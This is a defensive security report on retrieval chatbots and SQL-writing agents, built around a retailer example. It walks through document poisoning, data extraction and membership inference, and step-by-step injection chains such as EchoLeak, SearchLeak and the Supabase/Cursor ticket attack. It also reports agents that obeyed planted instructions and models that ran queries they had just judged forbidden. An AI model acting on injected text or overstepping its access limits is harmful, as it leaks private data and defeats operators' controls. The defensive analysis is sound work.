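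Other papers tested whether such attacks work in practice. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard datasets but significantly worse on the expanded ones. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier attacks work only when a document is too short for the indexing program to split. Splitting is still a weak defence, because *Confundo* also presents an attack that works after the document is split.

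An attacker needs to know less of the question than PoisonedRAG might suggest. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 162 long scientific questions and varied how many of the question's words the attacker knew. At least one planted document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions when the attacker knew two randomly chosen words, and for 89.5% with four. Someone who wants to falsify the heater's safety distance can easily guess that customers will type "heater" and "curtains". The experiment tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many of these documents would have changed an answer. Even when the attacker knew the whole question, genuine evidence still reached the top ten for about 55% of the questions in the full set of 300.

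More recent models resist some poisoning, but not all of it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against five LLMs. The attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios (46.7%) against GPT-5.3 and 14 (93.3%) against Llama 4. Even with so few scenarios, the gap between those two models is convincing, but smaller gaps are not.

These tests differ from the retailer's situation in two ways that make the heater manual more dangerous. First, most of them ask about public facts, which the LLM may have learned in training and can compare with the planted text. A model is unlikely to have learned the safety distance for one supplier's heater, so a stronger model may be no better at detecting a false one. Second, the attacker in these tests can add documents but can't change or delete genuine ones. A supplier can replace its own manual, leaving no correct passage for the chatbot to retrieve alongside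 the false one. The risk is much lower for the returns deadline, because several help pages written by staff give the right answer.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Retrieved documents can change how an LLM behaves even when none of them is hostile. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven LLMs on 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for help with malware. Each model answered each question twice, once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. An automatic judge decided whether each response was unsafe. Retrieval greatly increased the share of unsafe responses for eight of the models. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

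Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this, since 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. With safe sets alone, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without retrieval to 11.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate changed little, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B became slightly safer, but mainly because it performed the task poorly and often responded that the documents contained nothing relevant.

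An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses and found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. For example, one model used a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, but they did not test this explanation directly.

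In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by choosing the documents themselves. They gave five open models harmful questions with no documents, a document containing the answer, safe documents on the same topic, or random safe documents. Every model was least safe when the documents contained the answer. Safe documents on the same topic made one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, clearly less safe and another slightly less safe, while the other three stayed near or below their usual rate of unsafe answers. Random documents made all five safer, so a longer input can't be the whole explanation. Since safe documents make some models less safe but not others, the retailer has to test the model it uses with its own documents in place.

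A customer of the retailer might ask how to run the heater with its tip-over switch disabled. The LLM might refuse when it has no retrieved documents, but explain how once the retriever supplies the manual page on how the switch works. Checking the manual for false statements wouldn't prevent this answer, because the manual is accurate.

### Wrong answers with no attacker

Most wrong answers probably have more ordinary causes. A help page may be out of date, or two pages may disagree about the returns deadline. The indexing program can put a rule in one passage and its exception in the next, so that the retriever finds only the rule. The LLM can also get an answer wrong when it has the right passage. An and colleagues gave their eleven models 445 harmless questions whose answers were always among the retrieved paragraphs, and the best model answered 77.8% correctly. They also supplied irrelevant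 paragraphs and told the models to use nothing else. Phi-3-Medium still got 28.8% of the answers right, which means it was answering from memory. The models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but the second result shows that telling a model to use only the documents does not guarantee that it will.

A retriever that returns a distracting passage, such as one about the wrong heater, can do as much damage as an attacker. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the five models answered between 82% and 92% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right document. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 33% when the benchmark mixed distracting documents with limited evidence.

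The operator may have to pay for a chatbot's errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the man about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

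The decision does not bind other courts, and it is not evidence about RAG, because the airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning fits the help chatbot closely, since a customer who reads a wrong returns deadline on the retailer's own site is in much the same position as Moffatt. The facts were quite different in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), where a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had generated. The journalist who received the accusation had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that the product makes mistakes. A warning would probably help the retailer less, because the retailer intends customers to rely on the chatbot for its own policies.

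### Controlling what enters the index

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists several controls for retrieval systems, including approved-source lists, labels recording where text came from, filtering at retrieval and checks that documents are still current. The heater manual is a useful test of each because it came from an approved source.

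Restricting who can add documents still excludes many attackers. The retailer can require a second login step from suppliers, let each supplier upload manuals only for its own products, and hold every upload for staff approval. A reviewer could easily miss one wrong number in a 60-page manual, so the software should compare the new version with the old one and show only the changed lines. A safety distance that has fallen from 1 metre to 10 centimetres then stands out. The reviewer should confirm the change with the supplier by telephone, because the attacker may be reading messages sent to the supplier's account. The comparison also has to use the text that the indexing program extracts, since a PDF can contain words that are invisible on the page.

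The first version of a manual has no earlier version to compare it with. A supplier can also make an honest mistake and confirm it by telephone. For the few facts where an error could injure someone, such as distances, voltages and fuse ratings, the retailer could check new manuals against the product's safety certificate.

Recording provenance means storing with each passage who uploaded the document, when and through which account, which version it was, and who approved it. Provenance can't establish that a statement is true. The heater manual would have a flawless record because it arrived through the supplier's real account. But other controls depend on provenance. Without a record of the source, the application can't favour help pages over manuals, and the retailer can't find every passage that came from a compromised account. A recorded review date also lets the retailer remove pages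 that nobody has checked for a year, a common source of innocent errors.

Separate indexes limit which answers a false document can affect. In a single index, a heater manual could include a sentence giving customers a year to return any product, and the retriever might pick it for questions about returns. The retailer can put staff-written policies in one index and manuals in another, and have ordinary software decide which to search. The software would search only the policies for a question about returns, and only the heater's manual for a question asked on that heater's product page. A compromised supplier can then falsify answers only about its own products. Questions that need both indexes, such as whether a customer can return a heater that has scorched the curtains, are harder to handle, and the software will sometimes search the wrong index.

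PoisonedRAG's planted documents repeat the question, so an automatic filter could try to detect them by their text. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all of the question's significant words. This removed the planted copies of the question, but they warn that they had fitted the rule to the attack. Stricter versions can also sharply reduce the quality of results from clean documents. This would affect a help centre more than most, because many good help pages have the customer's question as their title.

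### Controlling the answer

Some defences are designed to stop a false passage from deciding the answer even if it gets through. In one method, the application gives the LLM each retrieved passage separately, collects an answer from each, and keeps what enough of them support. If four passages give a returns deadline of 30 days and one gives 365, the chatbot answers 30 days. With five passages that each yield an answer, a majority vote can withstand two planted passages but not three.

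*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a version of this method alongside two alternatives, using PoisonedRAG's texts and a small LLM, Llama-3-8B. One alternative, TrustRAG, filters out passages that conflict with the other passages or with the model's own knowledge. The other is an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The table gives the share of questions on which a second LLM judged that the answer endorsed the attacker's claim, when one of the five retrieved passages was planted. Most questions in Natural Questions ask for a single fact, while HotpotQA's require facts from more than one passage.

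| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 35% |
| Combining answers from isolated passages | 20% | 38% |
| Filtering conflicting passages (TrustRAG) | 7% | 11% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 55% | 61% |

Each figure covers 100 questions, except the 38%, which covers the 79 questions on which the judge reached a clear verdict. Isolating passages halved the attack's success on single-fact questions but did not reduce it on HotpotQA, probably because the LLM could no longer combine two passages. The cautious instruction made results worse on both sets, yet teams are likely to try it first because it is the easiest of the three defences to add.

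With five planted passages, the isolated-passage method repeated the false claim on 57% of questions in Natural Questions and 71% in HotpotQA, as expected when the attacker controls the vote. In the same comparison, TrustRAG did so on 3% and 10%. A defence that instead looks for unusual retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one passage was planted, but none when all five were.

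Dahal and Xiong also found that defences can create errors. Under a cruder measure, which counts any answer containing the attacker's claim as false, TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers on HotpotQA and introduced 20 new ones. When they read all 40, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the new errors. In the other 14 apparent errors, the chatbot had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG was therefore worth having in this test, although it did introduce some errors.

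These defences don't protect the customer with the heater. All the relevant passages come from the same altered manual, so there are no correct passages to outvote the false ones. TrustRAG's comparison with the model's own knowledge doesn't help either if the model's training data didn't cover this heater. The retailer should count votes by source rather than by passage, so that five copies of a sentence from one supplier count once. A manual that repeats a false returns deadline on five pages would then lose the vote to the other sources.

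Citations let readers check an answer against its source. They help staff most, because staff know what a procedure ought to contain. A customer who follows the link for the heater will find the same false distance in the supplier's manual and trust it more. Citations also don't move responsibility to the reader. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The application should at least confirm that the cited passage exists and contains the figure in the answer, which catches details that came from the LLM's training data instead of the source.

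The chatbot can also refuse to answer when the evidence is weak, for instance when no passage is similar enough to the question or when the sources conflict. This works well for innocent gaps, such as a product that has no manual yet, but less well against an attacker, because a planted passage that repeats the question will have a very high similarity score. If the chatbot refuses whenever sources conflict, one contradictory document would also be enough for an attacker to stop it from answering questions about returns. The retailer can avoid this by letting staff-written policies override manuals, and by sending the customer to a person when two policies of equal standing conflict. For safety questions about the heater, the retailer could require a figure that staff have checked against the certificate and have the chatbot refuse if there is none. This takes staff time for each product,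 but only a small part of the catalogue poses a fire risk.

### Removing a false document quickly

Suppose a customer reports that the chatbot recommended 10 centimetres. Deleting the manual from the document store isn't enough, because its passages are still in the vector index and the application may have cached old answers. The retailer needs one operation that removes the document, all of its passages and every cached answer that used them, then restores the last approved version. Staff should practise this operation. If the supplier's account was compromised, they should also suspend everything uploaded from it since the last date they trust the account was safe. This is quick if each passage is stored with its provenance.

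Finding the responsible document can be harder than removing it, especially when an answer drew on five passages. Lu and colleagues point to two systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, designed to trace a bad answer back to the texts that caused it. The retailer can make this much easier by logging the identifiers of the passages behind each answer. It can also use the log to find the conversations that included the false distance and email a correction to customers who were logged in. Anyone who asked without logging in may never see a correction, so the retailer should also put a notice on the heater's product page.

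## Disclosure of documents through a retrieval chatbot

Because `help_search` searches the same passages for everyone, a customer who asks how the retailer spots a fraudulent refund claim may get a full and accurate answer from the staff procedure for fraud checks. This is probably the most common way for a retrieval chatbot to disclose private text, and it can happen without an attacker and with the retriever and the LLM both working as designed.

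A system prompt instruction not to discuss staff procedures comes too late, because the procedure is already in the LLM's input. Huang (2023), in *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications*, recommends controlling access at retrieval, so that a marketing employee can't retrieve documents that only the research department may read. Huang offers no data, but the reasoning is sound because an LLM can't quote a passage it never received.

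### Filtering by permission

To filter passages by permission, the retrieval software needs a label on each passage showing who may read it, and it needs the user's identity, which has to come from the login. Some retrieval tools let the LLM write the search filter, for instance to limit results to one product. If the LLM also writes the permission part of the filter, it can leave that part out.

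The software can apply the filter before or after the search. Suppose customers are allowed to read 70,000 of the 100,000 passages in the index. A customer asks why a refund is taking so long, and the application retrieves ten passages, eight of them from staff procedures.

| | Filter after the search | Filter before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the search covers | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Ten closest passages | 2 permitted, 8 forbidden | 10 permitted |
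| Passages the LLM receives | 2 | 10 |

Either way, no forbidden text reaches the LLM. But filtering afterwards leaves only two passages for the answer, even if the eleventh-closest passage is a help page with the missing detail. Fetching 50 passages before filtering often works, but staff procedures on one subject tend to have similar vectors, so on some questions all 50 may be forbidden. Customers can also infer from unusually thin answers which subjects the retailer has internal documents about.

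Filtering first avoids both problems but has drawbacks. The eight extra passages may be only loosely related to the question, and distracting passages make answers worse, so the application still needs a minimum similarity score. To save time, large indexes compare the question with only some of the stored vectors, and a strict filter can make this search slow or cause it to miss good passages. Engineers should test the search with an account that can read very few documents.

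Since the retailer has only two audiences, it can put staff procedures in a separate index that the account serving customers cannot open. A bug in the filter then can't expose the procedures. A company with dozens of teams needs labels, and if its index is in a relational database, row-level security can enforce them.

Labels go out of date when permissions change between indexing runs. Suppose the indexing program copies permissions once a night, and on Monday morning an editor restricts a help page to staff because it explains how to avoid a fraud check. Customers can still retrieve the page until the next run. A clerk who leaves the fraud team also keeps access if the labels list people by name. Labels should name groups instead, and the software should look up the user's current groups for each question. To catch outdated document permissions, the application can filter on the stored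 labels first, then check the ten chosen passages against the document store's current permissions before it calls the LLM. If that check gets no response, the application should drop the passages.

Even when retrieval is filtered, a passage retrieved last week may remain in a saved conversation or a cached answer, so the application has to check the sources of both before reusing them. A filter also can't correct a wrong label. If someone saves a staff procedure in the public folder, the chatbot will treat it as public.

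### Drawing out a collection by repeated questions

An attacker who wants more than one answer can try to copy the document collection, most directly by putting a command in the question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses the broad category "aggregate extraction" for attacks that recover as much unknown content as possible. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) splits each query into a part that steers the retriever and a part that makes the LLM reveal what it received. According to *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026), existing attacks typically extract little. The attack it proposes varies its questions and estimates which topics the collection covers.

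An attacker can also collect facts by asking only ordinary questions, which a filter for suspicious commands won't catch. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGCrawler, a program that automates this approach. It has access only to the chatbot's final answers and starts from a rough idea of the subject. After each answer, it adds the things mentioned, and the relations between them, to a graph, then looks for gaps. In one example from a technical support service, the graph contains fixes for two known faults but not for a third, so the program asks about the third next. Earlier programs followed up whatever the last answer had mentioned, and tended to drift off the subject or return to material they had already covered.

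Yao and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the store that the retriever had selected at least once:

coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| / |D|

Here D(q) is the set of documents retrieved for question q, B is the number of questions, and |D| is the number of documents in the store. RAGCrawler averaged 66.8% coverage within 1,000 questions across four collections and four LLMs, and its best result was 84.4%.

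These figures overstate how much text an attacker would obtain. A document counts as covered once the retriever selects it, even if the answer reveals only one sentence of it. When Yao and colleagues built a substitute chatbot from the recovered material, its answers scored at most 0.699 for similarity to the original's. The percentages also depend on the size of the store. If the retriever selects five passages per question, 1,000 questions can reach at most 5,000 of the help chatbot's 100,000 passages, or 5%.

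Yao and colleagues also prove that an attacker who always asked the question expected to retrieve the most new documents would achieve, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions. No outside attacker can follow this strategy exactly, because the retrieved documents are hidden. RAGCrawler estimates each question's gain from its graph, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

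With a permission filter, an attacker who asks repeated questions can collect only what their account may already read. Such collection hardly matters for the retailer's help pages, but it might matter for suppliers' manuals if a supplier has licensed them on condition that nobody republishes them in bulk.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference means working out whether a chatbot's store contains a particular document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a chatbot tends to answer more accurately and consistently about a document it can retrieve, and that an attacker can measure the difference. In a hospital's system, even the presence of a patient's record may be confidential. A competitor with a leaked manual for an unannounced heater could test for the manual to infer whether the retailer plans to sell the heater.

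*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that tests whether a particular document is in a chatbot's store. It assumes that the attacker already has the document and sees only the chatbot's answers. The attack program, MEntA, writes five broad questions about the document, each meant to draw out several facts. It splits every answer into single claims and uses a language model to check whether the document implies each one. Supported claims raise the score, and "I don't know" replies lower it. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the document is in the store.

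MEntA was tested on three collections of scientific and medical texts and measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document from the store scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. MEntA reached up to 0.991, compared with 0.915 for an earlier attack that relies on yes-or-no questions. With one LLM, Phi4-14B, its AUC stayed at around 0.90 on all three collections when the chatbot rewrote questions, reordered passages or added noise to its output. As a detector, GPT-4 recognised only about 6% of the attack's questions. A detector based on similarity caught more of them but raised false alarms on up to 88% of harmless questions.

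Even with a high AUC, the attack can make many errors when few of the tested documents are in the store. Suppose a competitor tests 1,000 manuals, of which the retailer holds 10, with a threshold that catches 95% of those present and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag about 10 manuals and wrongly flag about 50. Two versions of the same manual would also be hard to tell apart, because both support most of the same claims. The attack is more dangerous when someone tests a single document that they already strongly suspect is in the store. *E-MIA* (2026) takes a related approach, turning checkable details of a document into exam-style questions in four formats.

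### Reconstructing text from embeddings

The vectors in the index, also called embeddings, aren't encrypted, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Someone who obtains one may be able to recover much of the passage behind it. One method is to train a neural network on many texts paired with their vectors from the same embedding model, then use it to draft a text from the stolen vector. The attacker computes the draft's vector, compares it with the stolen one and revises the draft to bring the two closer. Short passages should be easier to recover than long ones, since the vector has the same length for both.

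An attacker needs the vectors to reconstruct the text, and the help chatbot never shows them to anyone. The retailer's index also stores each vector next to its passage, so a thief who copied the index would already have the text. Reconstruction becomes a separate threat when a company believes vectors reveal nothing and sends them, without the text, to an outside host or an analytics team. The retailer should protect vectors as carefully as the source documents.

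### EchoLeak: sending data out without a tool

Permission filters limit what each person can retrieve, but they don't stop an outsider from stealing text through someone allowed to read it. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which exploits a flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

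1. An outsider emails an employee. The message is long and covers many workplace subjects, so that its passages resemble many different questions.
2. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets the email through, because the instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention an AI.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those subjects. The retriever puts the email into the LLM's input alongside internal material, and the LLM follows the email's instruction to write the most sensitive item it can find into a web address.
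4. Copilot's output filter removes ordinary links to outside sites, but it doesn't recognise another valid way of writing the same link.
5. The address belongs to an image, so the employee's browser requests it without a click. The page permits images only from listed sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetches any address it receives, and it passes the request and the data on to the attacker's server.

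The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. Every passage in this chain would have passed a permission check, because the employee could read both the email and the internal files.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send email itself. The LLM only wrote a web address as text, and the browser used it to send the data. The help chatbot's formatted answers expose it to the same risk.

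Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that the attack chain worked, but not that criminals used it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims it is new because the victim doesn't have to click anything or point the assistant to a hostile document.

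A year later, data could still leave Copilot in much the same way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot's search page. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites, and Bing then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has since fixed it.

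Lists of permitted sites failed in both Copilot cases and in the Salesforce case, where a listed domain had expired. A listed site is safe only if the attacker cannot take it over or make it forward a request.

### Conventional flaws in the store: McKinsey's Lilli

An attacker can also skip the LLM and go to the database behind it. In March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, said that its AI agent had done this to Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 endpoints saved users' searches to the database. It passed the search text safely as parameters but inserted the field names directly into the SQL. The agent used the field names, which can't be passed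 as parameters, for an ordinary SQL injection.

McKinsey responded in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), and an unnamed person close to the firm spoke to the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). Their accounts confirm only part of CodeWall's.

| Subject | CodeWall's claim | Response from McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
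| The flaw | SQL injection without a login, with power to read and write | McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability but did not describe it |
| The repair | McKinsey closed the open interfaces by 2 March | McKinsey said it fixed the issue within hours |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million within reach, unencrypted | McKinsey gave no number and found no evidence that anyone without authorisation had accessed client data |
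| Files | 728,000, with sensitive names and download addresses | The person told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk" |
| Retrieval passages | 3.68 million exposed | Not mentioned in the statement |
| System prompts | An attacker could have rewritten them | Not mentioned in the statement |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall's large numbers describe what its agent could reach, and it says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the flaws. McKinsey's statement covers only whether anyone accessed client data. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers, but that does not confirm them. No independent party has published a check of the totals.

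CodeWall's claim about the system prompts may be the more serious one. If it is right, changing one database row could have altered Lilli's answers to tens of thousands of consultants, without any new code that someone might notice. The retailer can prevent this by storing its prompts with the program's code, where the chatbot's database account can't change them. It should also test every interface behind the chatbot for missing login checks and SQL injection, as it would for any website.

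### Controls that survive a compromised model

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the LLM outputs. The table applies this distinction to the help chatbot, assuming an attacker controls everything the LLM writes.

| Control | Does it hold? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
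| Leaving a document out of the index | Yes | Theft from wherever else the document is stored |
| Permission filter in the retrieval software | Yes, if the LLM can't set the identity or the filter | Theft through a reader who has permission |
| Keeping outside text and private documents in separate LLM calls | Yes, if ordinary software separates them | Theft of the conversation itself |
| Blocking remote images and unapproved links | Yes, if it happens before the browser shows anything | Disclosure in the reply itself |
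| Rate limits | Yes, against bulk copying | A single damaging answer |
| Encrypting the index and logs | Yes, because the LLM has no part in it | Flaws in software that can decrypt them |
| Secrecy instructions and injection classifiers | No | Anything the LLM receives |

Leaving documents out of the index is the strongest of these controls and often takes the least effort. Few employees need a chatbot to explain fraud checks, and the fraud team can read the procedure where it is already stored. For documents that staff do need, an editor can index a version without the thresholds or customer names.

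EchoLeak worked because the LLM received a stranger's email and private files in the same input. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping these two kinds of text apart. The retailer's software could answer each question from either staff procedures or supplier manuals, but not both, so that an instruction hidden in a manual would never reach the LLM together with a procedure. The chatbot would be less useful for questions that need both.

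The retailer can block outside images without losing product pictures. The LLM outputs a product number, and the application inserts the picture from the retailer's own server. The application shouldn't load pictures from a supplier's server, even if every address is on a fixed list, because a choice among 16 pictures could still send four bits of information (log₂ 16) to whoever reads that server's log. Google has blocked outside images entirely in its Gemini assistant, according to a statement quoted by Checkmarx. Links also need filtering. The application can allow only exact addresses from approved documents and remove everything else, including anything the LLM adds to the end of an address. As SearchLeak showed, it has to do this to each piece of the answer before the browser receives it.

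Rate limits slow the copying of a whole collection. At 50 questions a day, RAGCrawler's 1,000 questions would take one account 20 days, though 20 accounts could ask them in a day. The limit does not stop MEntA, which needs only five questions per document, or a customer who asks one question about fraud checks.

In practice, access limits on the index matter more than encryption. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, but an injection like the one in Lilli goes through an application that can usually read the decrypted data. Search also has to compare vectors, and doing so while they stay encrypted may be too slow for live use. Huang warned in 2023 that many vector databases had no encryption of their own.

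Chat logs need at least as much protection, because they collect private text from every conversation in one place. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes databases left open to outsiders, where recording every interaction had made an ordinary configuration error much worse. If the retailer logs passage identifiers to trace false answers, it doesn't need to log the passages themselves, and it can delete conversations after a fixed period. The logged answers will still contain some private text. The chatbot's account should be able to add to the long-term log but not read it, so that a flaw in the web application exposes current conversations rather than several years of old ones.

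## Attacks on an agent that queries a database

The order agent's LLM writes SQL, and the retailer's software runs it under the `order_agent` account, which can read, change and delete every row in three tables. An attacker can exploit this by asking for another customer's data, or by leaving instructions in a field that the LLM will read in a later session. Someone with narrower access can combine permitted answers to work out information they aren't allowed to see. A request can also take so much computation that the database slows down for everyone.

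### Asking for someone else's data

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, introduced the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for prompt injection that makes an LLM generate harmful SQL. They built a small job-advertising website with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting LLMs to other software. LangChain sent the LLM each question with the database's schema (its list of tables and columns), ran the SQL that the LLM generated, and returned the results to the LLM, which wrote the answer. The chatbot's database account could run any statement on any table, much like `order_agent`.

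With the toolkit's standard prompt, an attacker could simply ask in plain English for the contents of the users table, or for a change to someone's telephone number, and the LLM wrote the query. Both requests worked in all 30 runs, as did a command to delete the table. Unlike ordinary SQL injection, this attack requires no knowledge of SQL and no flaw in a query that a programmer wrote.

Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. One allowed only `SELECT` statements. It stopped a simple request to ignore previous instructions, but it failed in all 30 runs when the request included a fake record showing that the database had already run the same command. Another gave the LLM the logged-in user's number and told it to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the LLM wrote a query that required the user number to be both 1 and 2, which no row can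 satisfy. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the LLM left out the check for user 1.

The attacks on prompt rules worked on all seven LLMs tested. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones refuse more, but models still followed access rules unreliably in later tests. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave four small or older models a user's permissions and a question about a database. GPT-4o-mini, with no worked examples in its prompt, refused 71% of the forbidden questions in one set and 76% in another. In the second set, about a third of its refusals were mistaken. When a separate LLM call checked each query against the permissions, the refusal rates for forbidden questions rose to 86% and 95%.

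Fei and Yang ran a similar test in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), using 21,502 combinations of question and user role on 53 databases. Many systems that scored well with unrestricted access did much worse once the roles applied. In one type of failure, the model reasoned correctly that the user lacked permission and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. A sensible explanation from the order agent is therefore not evidence that its SQL is safe. Fei and Yang still want the database to enforce the rules. They test the LLM because an honest user gets no answer when the database rejects a query.

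Attackers often need to learn the layout of the database first. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, a test agent built by the security company Trend Micro. A logged-in customer got Pandora to reveal the name of the employee table, but a direct request for the records failed. The customer then supplied made-up questions and answers that linked his own name to the restricted tables, and the agent returned the records even though its prompts prohibited this. Park gives no success rate, so the example shows only that the attack is possible.

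A request that looks harmless can also expose other people's data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a guide to every tax table, with a few sample rows from each. The sample rows contain other people's tax records. At the retailer, an innocent customer called J. Smith could ask where her parcel is and receive another J. Smith's address because the LLM searched by name.

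Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the LLM usually doesn't create the vulnerability in such attacks, but passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output. This describes the order agent well. The underlying fault is that the database can't identify the customer behind a query, and the retailer can correct this with better database permissions, whichever LLM it uses.

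### Instructions in a stored field

Suppose a customer types instructions to an LLM into an order note. The retailer's website saves the note with a parameterised query, which prevents an ordinary SQL injection. Three weeks later, an employee asks the order agent about the order, and the note enters the LLM's input. The parameterised query doesn't protect the LLM, which makes no firm distinction between instructions and data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious product description while summarising products and then deletes a table.

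Pedro and colleagues tested two attacks that placed text in a job advertisement. The first used an instruction to report that there were no jobs. It worked in every run on a chatbot limited to one query per question, and in 60% of runs on an agent that could make several. The second attack required an agent. When a user asked about jobs, the agent first replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, then ran the original query and left the malicious advertisement out of its answer. This worked in all 30 runs with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 resisted it, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but their answers showed signs of the attack.

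The Supabase demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, in July 2025, used the same method. The developer's coding assistant, Cursor, reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLMs to tools. Willison quotes the firm's description:

1. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the coding assistant.
2. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor connects under an account that row-level security does not restrict.
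3. The LLM reads the ticket and follows its instructions to fetch everything in a private table called `integration_tokens`.
4. It adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

The only database access the attacker needed was the ability to file a ticket. The developer asked an ordinary question, so training staff to avoid risky questions would not have helped.

This was a demonstration, and Supabase replied in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It also disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, writing that the security stays in force but the connection may have higher privileges. The connection did have higher privileges in this case, so the distinction makes no practical difference to the owner of the private table.

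Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to obey instructions found inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. It acknowledged that the warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A read-only connection would have stopped the assistant from writing to the ticket, but a planted instruction could still have made it show private data to whoever was asking. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. The retailer can follow this advice for its developers' coding assistants, but not for the order agent, because that agent has to change live orders.

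The damage can also spread beyond the database. In another of Park's scenarios, a customer-service employee asks an agent to summarise a purchase record that contains instructions a customer entered as feedback or delivery details. The agent, which can send email, follows the instructions and sends colleagues a fake security notice with a link to a malicious site. They are more likely to trust the message because it comes from inside the company.

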